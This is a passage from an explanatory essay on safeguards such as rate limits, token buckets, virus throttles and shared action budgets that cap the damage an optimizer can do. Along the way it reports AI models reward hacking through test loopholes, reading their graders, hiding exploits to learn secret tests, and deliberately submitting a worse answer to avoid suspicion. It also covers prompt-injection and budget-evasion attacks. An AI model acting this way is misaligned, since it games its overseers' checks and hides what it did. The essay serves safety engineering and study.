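# Safeguards that bound damage without keeping pace with the optimizer

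## Why a safeguard might not need to keep pace with an optimizer

An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever raises a score. Trained AI systems and firms working under sales targets are both examples. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Schools use test results as a proxy for education, and companies use customer ratings as a proxy for good service. An optimizer games its proxy when it raises the score without improving what the score stands for, or while making that worse. Economists call this tendency Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in work on monetary policy. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking.

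The obvious remedy for gaming is metric revision, in which overseers find the gaming and change the proxy. Another remedy leaves the proxy alone and caps the damage. For example, a bank can limit cash card withdrawals to $500 a day without having to work out how thieves think. Limits of this kind are speed-independent safeguards, meaning that their guarantee holds however fast the optimizer adapts, and nobody has to update them in response.

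### The race between gaming and revision

Changing a metric can open a loophole. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying for tails instead and opened the bounty to the public. People could now collect the bounty without killing the rat. Soon people saw tailless rats running through the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had started rat farms. When the scheme ended, the farmed rats went free and the population surged.

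John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that such episodes arise when someone attaches consequences to a proxy and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. Those actions often take less effort, and training or natural selection can find them without any bad intent. When the overseer changes the proxy in response, the search resumes, and every change creates new ways to exploit it. The biologists McCoy and Haig named this arms race the "proxy treadmill". John and colleagues see it in academic life, where universities keep adding measures of research quality and researchers keep learning to game them.

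*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a step as a sign of overoptimization if the model's proxy score, Ĵ, rises while its real task performance, J, falls. It adds that an exploit can also raise Ĵ without changing J. Detecting either case requires an independent measurement of J, which overseers often lack.

*RecEvolve* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that improves recommender systems. The agent cut the batch size, the number of examples a model handles at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000, and the metrics jumped. The model's task was to pick the right item out of those in its batch, so a smaller batch left fewer wrong answers to choose from, which made the task easier without improving the recommendations. People noticed and rolled the change back. Similar exploits by game-playing agents typically force researchers to revise the proxy, rethink the task or add constraints,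 according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report an experiment that bears directly on how long a revision holds. They trained a coding model on rewards from an incomplete set of automated tests with three known loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed which programs really worked. By the end of the run, about 65% of the model's solutions passed the flawed tests but failed nearly all of the tests in the complete set.

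The researchers then went back to a point where the rate was 40%, made three copies of the model and patched two of the three loopholes for each copy. This helped little, as gaming through the one remaining loophole reached 61%, 54% and 49% in the three copies after sixty more training steps.

Another copy trained for 80 steps on the complete tests, and its rate of gaming fell to 3%. When the flawed tests came back, the rate returned to a sustained 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for a model starting fresh. Correct scoring had suppressed the behaviour without removing the ability. Beigi and colleagues studied only coding tasks with loopholes they knew about in advance, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the result counts against relying on revision alone.

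When overseers fix each metric only after it has been gamed, a faster optimizer leaves them exposed more of the time. Suppose each new metric works for 60 days before the optimizer games it, and overseers then need 14 days to find the gaming and fix the metric. They are exposed for 14 days in every 74, about a fifth of the time. If the optimizer becomes 7.5 times faster, the ratio in the rebound experiment, and overseers still need 14 days, each metric works for only 8 days. They are then exposed for 14 days in every 22, nearly two thirds of the time.

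More training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, may also make the model exploit loopholes more often. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey describes this evidence as suggestive because the comparison covers only one model family.

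Stronger evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They studied how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Ordinary testing cannot settle this, because a model that pursues its developers' aims behaves the same as one that pursues a high grade as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

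So the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents had the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the copies:

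grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it) − (rate of the style when the grader opposes it and the other authority favours it)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The test sets the two against each other because a model that learns only of the grader's preference might adopt the style if it infers that users like it too. As a check, the researchers trained models to please one known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. Outside those tasks, it was less accurate for the model trained to please users.

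They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

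The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), shows that 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so its honesty appeared when it learned that honesty scored well. The upward trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations, and a released model with safety training might behave differently. Still, a model of this sort will tend to adapt to whatever a revised grader rewards. This improves its behaviour if the new grader is right, but if the grader has a flaw, the model can shift to exploiting it, and overseers can't tell from a good score which has happened.

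Revising the metric is still useful. John and colleagues stress that proxies under pressure to fail do not always fail. Some stay informative even as everyone inflates them, and some are so tightly bound to the goal that faking them is impossible. A better metric also makes the optimizer more useful. But revision cannot limit the loss between the start of the gaming and the fix.

### A guarantee over all behaviours

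Much of the evidence for an AI system's safety is a prediction that because the system behaved well in tests, it will probably behave well in use. A speed-independent safeguard lets evaluators instead consider everything the system could do while the limit holds and work out how much damage the worst action would cause. If that damage is tolerable, they don't need to know which action the optimizer will choose. Faster learning brings the system to the worst action sooner, but the calculation already assumes the system takes that action from the start.

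The basic sum is short:

total harm ≤ maximum harm per day × response time in days

Response time is the time it takes to detect the problem plus the time it takes to halt the system, measured from when the harm starts to when it stops. If the harm on any day cannot exceed the maximum, the total harm cannot exceed the maximum times the number of days.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer customer complaints and grant credits, and scores it on customer ratings. The payment system lets the agent grant up to 5,000 credits in any 24 hours, each worth at most $50. Customers who receive credits tend to leave good ratings, so the agent may learn to give one to anyone who writes in. It can give away at most 5,000 × $50, or $250,000, a day. If the company needs two days to notice and shut the agent off, it loses at most $500,000 in credits, however clever the agent is.

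IBM found a similar case in which a customer-service agent approved refunds outside company policy after refunds had brought it positive reviews, according to Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report relaying CNBC.

Suppose the company in the example revises its metric to subtract the cost of credits from the rating. The agent might learn to wear down unhappy customers until they leave without rating it. The company would then have to revise the metric again, and perhaps again after that. The ceiling on credits stays at $250,000 a day through every revision.

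The $500,000 bound is the most the company could lose. Many of the 5,000 credits would go to people with real complaints, so the true loss would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. But a cap low enough to make the company comfortable may refuse deserving customers when complaints are unusually high. The cap and the response time can substitute for each other. Halving either lowers the bound to $250,000, while a response time of ten days raises it to $2.5 million.

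The sum doesn't depend on why the system misbehaves, so it covers mistakes as well as gaming. Știrile ProTV also reports on a drinks manufacturer whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels, treated them as an error signal and kept ordering more production, which left several hundred thousand surplus cans. No gaming was involved, but a daily cap on production orders would still have bounded the surplus.

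### What the bound takes for granted

Every bound of this form depends on three assumptions: something outside the optimizer enforces the limit, the limit applies to the harm that matters, and someone notices and acts.

In the credit example, the payment system enforces the cap. It refuses credit number 5,001, and the agent cannot raise the cap. If the company had only written the cap into the agent's instructions, it would again have to predict the agent's behaviour. Keeping enforcement separate from the agent matters because models under strong optimization sometimes target the systems that score them. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples on some evaluations. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information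 about a secret set of tests. It would be rash to assume that such models will leave a limit alone when getting past it would raise their score.

Counting the right harm is harder, because the problem with proxies recurs here. The $250,000 covers credits, but not a promise of free repairs that the company must later honour, or a customer's address given to a stranger. A cap is under less pressure than a score, since nothing rewards the agent for making the capped number look good. But capping one route makes the open routes relatively more attractive, much as gaming in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues moved to whichever loophole remained. Engineers can reduce the problem by placing the cap where all harm of one kind has to pass, for instance on every payment that leaves the company, not only those labelled "credit".

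Finally, the two-day response time depends on people and procedures. John Bruggeman, the security chief of the technology firm CBTS, says in Știrile ProTV's report that a company needs both a stop button and someone who knows how to use it. Stopping an agent connected to payment platforms and internal workflows may require several simultaneous shutdowns. Overseers can also fail to notice a problem, especially when the system influences what they see. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If nobody notices, neither the response time nor the product has an upper limit.

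### Sudden harm, slow accumulation and the five mechanisms

The formula works best for sudden harm. If an agent jumps from a few hundred credits a day to 5,000, the increase will show up in the next day's accounts, so the two-day estimate is reasonable. The formula works less well for slow accumulation, where steps that are each too small to trigger any limit add up to large total harm. Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft, told CNBC that autonomous systems often fail silently and at scale, with small errors building up over time before the organisation notices. A daily ceiling offers little protection against an agent that grants slightly more credits each week, or in the settings that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls low-stakes, where no small number of decisions matters much.

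Engineers have five main ways to build a ceiling. A rate limit caps actions or effects per unit of time, as the 5,000-credit rule does. An action budget caps the running total and blocks further actions once that cap is reached, so the loss stays bounded even if nobody is watching. A tripwire halts the system or alerts a person when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, which shortens the response time. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what a system can read, change or contact, which rules out whole kinds of harm. A staged rollout releases a system to a small group first, and to larger groups only if checks pass, so an early failure reaches few people.

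## Rate limits on actions

The cap of 5,000 credits a day is the simplest kind of rate limit. Engineers more often use a token bucket, which allows short bursts while limiting the average rate.

### How a token bucket works

A token bucket is a software counter. Each token permits one action. The bucket has a capacity b, the most tokens it can hold, and a refill rate r, the number of tokens it gains per second, hour or day.

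1. The bucket starts full, with b tokens.
2. New tokens arrive at rate r. When the bucket is full, extra tokens go to waste.
3. When the system tries to act, the limiter checks for a token. If it finds one, it removes the token and lets the action through.
4. If the bucket is empty, the limiter either refuses the action or holds it until the next token arrives.

The most actions possible in any stretch of time t follows directly. The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start, and at most r × t more arrive before the end. Every action uses up one token, so

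actions in time t ≤ b + r × t

Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives the same bound for data on a network.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses a bucket with a capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 20 per second for most requests that only read information about a customer's virtual servers. A program that has been idle can therefore send 100 requests at once, but no more than 1,300 in a minute (100 + 20 × 60). Over an hour the maximum is 72,100, of which the initial burst accounts for only 100.

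Over short periods, the burst can add substantially to the total. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent gives its bucket a capacity of 5,000 credits and a refill rate of 5,000 a day. After a quiet spell, the agent could grant 10,000 credits in 24 hours, twice what the company intended. To limit every 24-hour period to at most 5,000, the capacity plus one day's refill must not exceed 5,000. A capacity of 500 and a refill rate of 4,500 a day would work. Over the company's two-day response time, the agent could then grant at most 500 + 2 × 4,500 = 9,500 credits, worth $475,000.

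### Refusing or delaying, and sharing a limit

The bound is the same whether the limiter refuses excess actions or delays them. When requests to one AWS service exceed its limits, the sender may get the error "429 Too Many Requests" and can try again later. A limiter that delays puts the excess in a queue. This is gentler on honest users, who wait briefly after a mistake instead of having a request fail, and a growing queue is a useful sign that something is wrong. But harmful actions in the queue will still go ahead unless someone clears it. Refusal is safer for actions that could do damage if they ran late, such as a share purchase at an old price.

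Engineers also have to decide which agents share a bucket. If a company gives each of its n agents a bucket, the bound on their combined actions is n × (b + r × t), which rises with every agent it adds. A single shared bucket keeps the bound at b + r × t however many agents there are, but one busy agent can use up the tokens the others need.

Many systems apply both a shared limit and a per-user limit. In an example from AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, all users on a basic plan share 100 requests a minute. One user who sends 80 leaves only 20 for everyone else, so the administrator adds a limit of 20 per person. Each request must then fall within both limits.

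### The virus throttle

Computer worms gave researchers an early reason to want a limit that works without knowledge of the attacker. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually by trying many network addresses to find vulnerable computers. Antivirus software of the time recognised worms by signatures, distinctive pieces of their code. Experts had to write a new signature for each worm, which kept spreading while they worked. Overseers face the same problem when they revise a metric after each exploit.

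In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Labs, proposed limiting the harm an infected machine could do to others by restricting the rate of its connections to new machines only. A worm contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, whereas a healthy computer contacts new machines slowly and mostly returns to those it has used recently. The limit needed no signatures, so it could work against a worm nobody had seen before.

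Twycross and Williamson built the limiter and tested it on real worms (*Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, 2003). Their program keeps a "working set" of up to five recently contacted addresses. A connection to an address in the set goes through at once. If the address is new and the set has room, the program adds the address and lets the connection through. If the address is new and the set is full, the request joins a queue.

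Once a second, the program releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same address. It adds that address to the working set and, if the set is full, removes the oldest one. In normal use the queue rarely holds more than a few requests. If it reaches 100, the program blocks all new connection attempts from the machine.

Twycross and Williamson measured how long the throttle took to reach this halt, using two real worms, Nimda and SQLSlammer, and a harmless test worm with an adjustable speed.

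| Worm | Attempts per second | Time to halt | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| SQLSlammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

Faster worms stopped sooner because they filled the queue more quickly. A worm that tries 20 new machines a second adds 20 requests to the queue each second while the throttle releases one, so the queue should reach 100 in about 5.3 seconds (100 ÷ 19), close to the measured time. By contrast, when overseers rely on revising metrics, a faster optimizer gains an advantage over them.

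The throttle also seemed to cause little trouble for ordinary users. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no slowdown. When Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network, the throttle raised no false alarms. They described these results as preliminary.

The throttle stops a machine from infecting others but doesn't stop it from being infected, so how well it protects a network depends on how many machines have it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable machines and repeated each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttling a quarter of the machines cut the worm's traffic by about a quarter, and throttling half cut it by over half, but in both cases the worm reached all 16 slightly sooner than it had without throttles.

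The worm slowed down only when three quarters of the machines had throttles. It then infected about half the machines in the time it had previously taken to infect them all, and it had not infected the rest after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm could not spread at all. A few machines without throttles were enough to do most of the damage, at least on a network this small.

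### Worms slow enough to pass

A worm that contacts fewer than one new machine a second would never build up a queue. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had already warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) of a worm that would be even harder to notice. It would make no connections of its own and spread only along those people were making anyway, so it would produce almost no unusual pattern of communication, and a limit on new connections would not catch it.

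Staniford and colleagues examined a month of file-sharing traffic at a large university to estimate how far such a worm could spread. About 5,800 university computers had exchanged data with 9 million distinct outside addresses. Together, the computers made 5 to 10 million connections a day, an average of one every 50 to 100 seconds per computer. That is well within the throttle's allowance of one new machine a second. The researchers concluded that a slow worm could plausibly take over more than 10 million machines. Their estimate was based on real, normal traffic, but they had no such worm to study, and an address is not always a separate computer.

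Their model of a fast worm, Code Red, also helps to explain why slowing something that copies itself may not contain it. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of machines that each infected one can infect per hour at the start. Then

rate of change of a = K × a × (1 − a)

A worm spreads faster as it infects more machines, until it runs short of vulnerable ones. Staniford and colleagues found that a spread rate of K = 1.8 per hour fitted the first outbreak of Code Red. At that rate, the worm takes about 5 hours to go from 1% to 99% of vulnerable machines. A limit that cuts K to a tenth stretches this to about 51 hours, but the worm still reaches nearly all of them. This calculation leaves out repairs, and two extra days could give people time to install a fix. Staniford and colleagues estimated that people fixed slightly more than half of the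 vulnerable systems in the 11 days before Code Red's second outbreak.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Rumours on a messaging app spread in a similar way, since each person who forwards one gives more people the chance to forward it. In 2018, after false rumours of child abduction had led to lynchings in India, WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* announced a trial that would limit users there to forwarding a message to five chats at once. The limit elsewhere was 20, according to Fortune (2019), and in January 2019 the company moved to five worldwide. The rule applies to each act of forwarding rather than to a period of time, but it is likewise meant to reduce how much any one person can add to the spread.

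*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) examined whether forwarding limits stop a rumour or only delay it. The researchers collected messages from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around election time, and mapped which groups had members in common. They then simulated a rumour spreading across this map from one random user. Everyone who saw it had some chance of passing it on to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit being tested. WhatsApp still allowed 256 for broadcast lists.

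The limits delayed the rumour, but highly viral content still reached the whole network. Melo and colleagues report a slowdown of about tenfold in their results and up to a hundredfold in their conclusion, where they compare a limit of five with one of 256. A delay can still prevent some of the harm if people lose interest before a rumour has spread far. With a limit of five, a rumour had to circulate for about 100 rounds of the simulation to reach more than half of users. In the real data, 80% of images lasted no more than two days, although in India two days could be enough to reach half the users in these groups.

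In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limit so that users could forward a "highly forwarded" message to only one chat at a time. The company then reported a 70% fall in such messages, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). This suggests the limit had a large effect on forwarding, but users can also save a picture and post it as a new message, which may not carry the label that triggers the limit.

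Later research gives some reason to doubt the label. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini et al., 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. It found that users could easily get around the limits, and that 59% of duplicates of content WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" did not carry the label. The number of labelled messages can therefore fall more than the actual spread of their content.

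Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, studied 5.1 million messages that users in northern India had donated from nearly 6,000 groups in 2023 and 2024, while the limits were in force. They reconstructed how messages travelled between groups and found that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda all spread more widely than harmless viral messages. They estimated that propaganda passed from each group to 3.8 others on average, compared with 3.5 for harmless viral content. This difference compounds at each of the four or five steps in a chain.

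Liu and colleagues had no comparable data from a period without limits, so they could not measure how much the limits helped. Their study does show that harmful messages kept an advantage under a rule that treats all content alike.

### Rate limits on AI agents

Companies that host AI agents now offer similar controls. In AWS's AgentCore, agents can reach tools and AI models through a gateway that checks their requests and enforces the limits. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* stresses that the gateway does this outside the agent's code, so the limits hold however the agent behaves.

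The gateway can limit requests, open connections and the amount of text that a model reads and writes. AWS offers all three because an agent can stay within one limit while exhausting a service in another way. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool sends many requests. One that reasons at length may send few requests but generate a lot of text, and a long research session can hold a connection open while transferring very little data.

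A limit on the number of actions bounds the harm only if each action has a maximum size. On the AWS gateway, a request that takes 50 milliseconds and one that runs for 90 seconds both count as one. In the credit example, the limit of $50 per credit is what turns 5,000 credits into $250,000. If the agent could choose the amount, the same cap would put no ceiling on the loss. The full bound is

total harm ≤ number of agents × (b + r × t) × maximum harm per action

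where each agent has its own bucket.

If actions grow larger, a rate limit can cap their total size instead of their number. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a common version for networks in which each byte of data, rather than each packet, uses one token. This is harder when the size isn't known in advance. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the gateway estimates the length of the text going into a model but can measure the length of the reply only afterwards, so usage can briefly exceed the limit.

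The number of agents can grow too. Suppose an agent may take 100 actions and start one copy of itself every hour, and each copy has the same limits. After ten hours there are 1,024 agents, which together can take more than 100,000 actions an hour without breaking a rule. Even a fixed number of agents, each within its own limit, can overuse a shared resource.

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the documentation for a service that runs AI agents on software projects, gives an example of how agents can multiply, in which a workflow starts three agents and each of those starts three more. By default, a workflow can assign work to only one agent, so the agents form a chain instead of a growing tree. Project owners can raise this limit, but they cannot turn off a ten-second delay between assignments.

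Rate limits can also miss actions because of exemptions or the way they identify callers. GitHub lets project owners limit how often each person starts a workflow, but by default the limit does not apply to anyone with permission to change the project. On the AWS gateway, an agent that signs in under its own identity instead of its user's is not subject to that user's limits. AWS also warns administrators against assigning buckets by an identifier that changes with every request, since each request could then get a new bucket.

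The guarantee also depends on whether requests still go through when the limiter fails. If AWS's rate-limiting service is unavailable, the gateway lets requests through, so AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* tells customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. Letting requests through keeps a business running during a fault, but it removes the limit until the fault is fixed. A limiter meant to contain a dangerous system would have to block requests when it fails.

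### Time to respond

Since b + r × t keeps growing as long as the system runs, a rate limit mainly provides time to intervene. The virus throttle does this automatically, cutting off the machine when its queue reaches 100. Without an automatic halt, someone has to notice the problem and act. In the WhatsApp simulation, Melo and colleagues found a chance to intervene at around 50 rounds, when many users had seen a rumour but had not yet passed it on. They suggested disabling forwarding of the rumour or temporarily restricting suspect users. WhatsApp would first have to identify the rumour, which is difficult because encryption prevents the company from reading messages.

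Overseers of an AI agent usually have more information and more direct control. On the AWS gateway, an administrator can set an agent's rate to zero, and the block takes effect within 30 seconds, so most of the response time is spent noticing the problem. The company's bucket holds 500 credits and refills at 4,500 a day, so each hour before someone notices can cost up to another $9,375. If nobody notices for a year, the agent can give away $82 million without exceeding its limit.

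## Budgets that cap the running total

An action budget stops the possible loss from growing with time. The company with the customer-service agent could set a budget of $450,000 a month and have the payment system refuse all further credits once the agent has granted that much. At the fastest rate its token bucket allows, the agent would spend the budget in just under two days.

A rate limit's bound rises every day. Under a budget B, the bound is

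total charges ≤ B

for as long as nobody refills the budget. A charge is the amount an action takes from the budget. It could be one unit per action, the price in dollars or an estimate of the harm.

The company should keep both limits. Without the rate limit, a fast agent could spend the month's budget in a minute, and customers with real complaints would get nothing until the next month. The rate limit gives staff almost two days to step in before the money runs out.

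### Reserving the charge before the action

A budget fails if two agents can spend the same money. Suppose $50 remains and two agents each want to grant a $50 credit. If the system checks the balance first and records the payment later, both agents may pass the check before either payment appears, and the company pays out $100.

Database engineers have long avoided this problem by setting the money aside before the transaction. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, apply the method to fleets of AI agents. Trusted software stands between the agents and the outside world and keeps the accounts:

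1. An agent proposes an action, and the software works out the charge c.
2. **Reserve.** The software checks every account the action draws on, such as the agent's own, its team's and the whole company's. In each one, the amount reserved plus the amount spent plus c must not exceed the budget. If any account falls short, the software refuses the action. Otherwise it adds c to the reserved amount in all of them.
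3. **Confirm.** Once the action has gone through, the software moves c from "reserved" to "spent".
4. **Cancel.** If the action fails or someone reverses it, the software releases c.

The software checks the budget and reserves the charge in one indivisible step, so no other agent can reserve money in between. Suppose the company's budget is $250,000, with $200,000 spent and $30,000 reserved. The software would refuse an order with a $26,000 charge, because the total would be $256,000, but it could accept one with a $20,000 charge.

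The accounts also have to stay correct when faults occur. A confirmation that arrives twice must count once, and a crash must not erase the balance. Reservations must expire, or an agent could block the others by reserving money and never using it. In a test on one machine, a reservation and confirmation took 2.6 microseconds. A real system would be slower because it would have to save every change and coordinate between machines.

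### Counting actions or pricing their lasting loss

The simplest budgets count actions. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested such limits against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. For instance, a planted log entry might get an agent to keep restarting a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

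On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended test tasks, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 53.7% of the time. Limits on single actions, which a language model drew from the user's request, cut this to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals, such as "at most three emails", cut it to 9.1%. When not under attack, the agent completed 65% of its tasks both with and without the limits on totals. On a set of telecom tasks, adding limits on totals reduced attack success only from 17.2% to 14.7%.

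RATION also limits the number of tool calls and the amount of text an agent uses, based on what similar tasks needed in the past. These limits are softer because when an agent is about to exceed one, the software prompts it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half. There is no fixed maximum for an agent that keeps going, and after six increases the limit is more than 11 times its original value.

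Counting works badly when actions differ greatly in how much harm they can do. A cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract each count as one, so a cap tight enough for contracts would block harmless drafts. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead charge for the loss that is likely to remain after cancellations, refunds and other recovery. Since nobody knows that loss in advance, they use a cautious estimate:

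c = the amount that the remaining loss will not exceed in 95% of cases

In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but sometimes much less, so the charge against the budget is 52% of the value. A $15,000 order uses up $7,800 of the budget, although its average loss is $3,750. When the fleet handled a mix of refundable and final orders, charging by type let it do 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the orders' full value. When the types were more alike, it did 1.2 times as much.

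*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows a similar idea from insurance. Software prices each action in advance and allows it only if the remaining reserve covers the price. Otherwise the software can substitute a safer action or escalate the decision. But as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out, this design covers only a single agent's run. If many agents each have a separate reserve, their combined losses can still exceed what the company can bear.

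### A simulated fleet of purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their shared budget on a simulated fleet of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and can place orders of up to $50,000, within its own rate limit. The budget is $250,000, the amount the company is willing to risk in unrecoverable losses over a trading day.

The simulated day has 1,000 steps. In a normal step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. Then a warning of rising prices makes it sensible for every agent to buy at once, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the agents propose about 24 orders during the normal steps and 125 during the burst.

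With only the limits on each agent, the fleet's losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit, even though every order had passed its own checks. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. They averaged 0.48 times the limit because each order is charged to the budget at 52% of its value, while the average loss is 25%.

The difference widened as the fleet grew and the company's limit stayed at $250,000:

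| Agents | Losses with per-agent limits only | Losses with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | about 0.48 × the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 × the limit | about 0.48 × the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 × the limit | about 0.48 × the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 × the limit | about 0.48 × the limit |

In another test, a simulated attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass each agent's cap. The per-agent limits let through the full amount. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer, because two half-sized transfers use as much of the budget as one full-sized transfer.

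An alternative is to monitor losses and halt the fleet when they reach the limit. With instant information, losses under this reactive halt ended at 1.03 times the limit. When the information arrived 50 steps late, the length of the whole burst, they reached 2.2 times the limit. A halt can only react to orders the agents have already placed, whereas the budget blocks an order before it takes effect.

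### When the charges are too low

These results assume that the charges are right. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the charges, and L₁, L₂ and so on are the real losses, the software guarantees only the first of these statements:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ B

A budget can guarantee a cap on total charges only if the software correctly identifies who is spending, keeps one consistent balance and gets its charges from a trusted source. That cap limits real losses only if the charges add up to at least as much as the losses.

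Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deliberately broke this condition. When they halved the charges, real losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. A halved charge is 26% of an order's value and the average loss is 25%, so losses only slightly worse than average can exceed the limit. When the charges were four times too high, the software refused so much that the fleet carried out only 5% of the business it proposed. Operators will notice that mistake quickly, but when charges are too low, the accounts look healthy even as losses grow.

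Wrong labels did more damage. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and the fleet exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. The proposed defence has the software assign the label itself, using the tool and the details of the request, and charge the highest matching rate for anything it can't identify. People still have to write and check the list of labels.

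Losses that rise together are harder to limit. The researchers simulated a burst in which the average recovery fell from 75% to 25%. Orders lost an average of 75% of their value during the burst but were charged at only 52%, and the fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if it happened almost immediately. With a five-step delay, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a ten-step delay was no better than leaving the charges unchanged.

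Real agents may well act alike in this way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined records from AgentDojo, a security test in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same external action.

The 95% rule also misses rare, large losses. An action with a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and no other possible loss is charged nothing, because it loses nothing in more than 95% of cases. An agent could take 100 such actions without using any of the budget, though their expected loss is $400,000. An optimizer that profits from such gambles could exploit this gap. Charging each action its average loss in the worst 5% of cases would close the gap, and the charge in this example would be $80,000 per action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that this measure, known as expected shortfall, adds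 up more reliably, but they did not use it in their simulation.

### Refilling the budget

A company has to refill the budget eventually to keep operating, so the bound over n periods is n × B. The credit agent's budget of $450,000 a month allows $5.4 million a year. This is far less than the $82 million possible under the rate limit alone, but the total still grows with time. An agent could also spend one month's budget on the last evening and the next month's the following morning.

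Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attacker who spread a campaign over three budget periods. When the budget reset each period, 72% of the campaign got through. They also tried a single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the company's limit for one period. They found that a flat budget of this kind either blocks ordinary work or has no effect ("an outage or a no-op").

Routine orders typically use about 85% of one period's budget, so they would exhaust the long budget before the end of the second period, and nobody could buy anything in the third. A budget large enough to cover all three periods of routine orders would avoid this, but it would leave the attacker plenty to spend if business was quiet.

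Apple's early system for collecting data privately shows how far a refilled budget can be from a real cap. The system used differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what anyone can learn about a person from data. The user's device added random noise to each item before sending it. A number called ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. When ε is 1, any given report is at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely under the person's true data as under any alternative. Losses add up across reports, so two such reports have a total ε of at most 2 and a maximum ratio of about 7.4.

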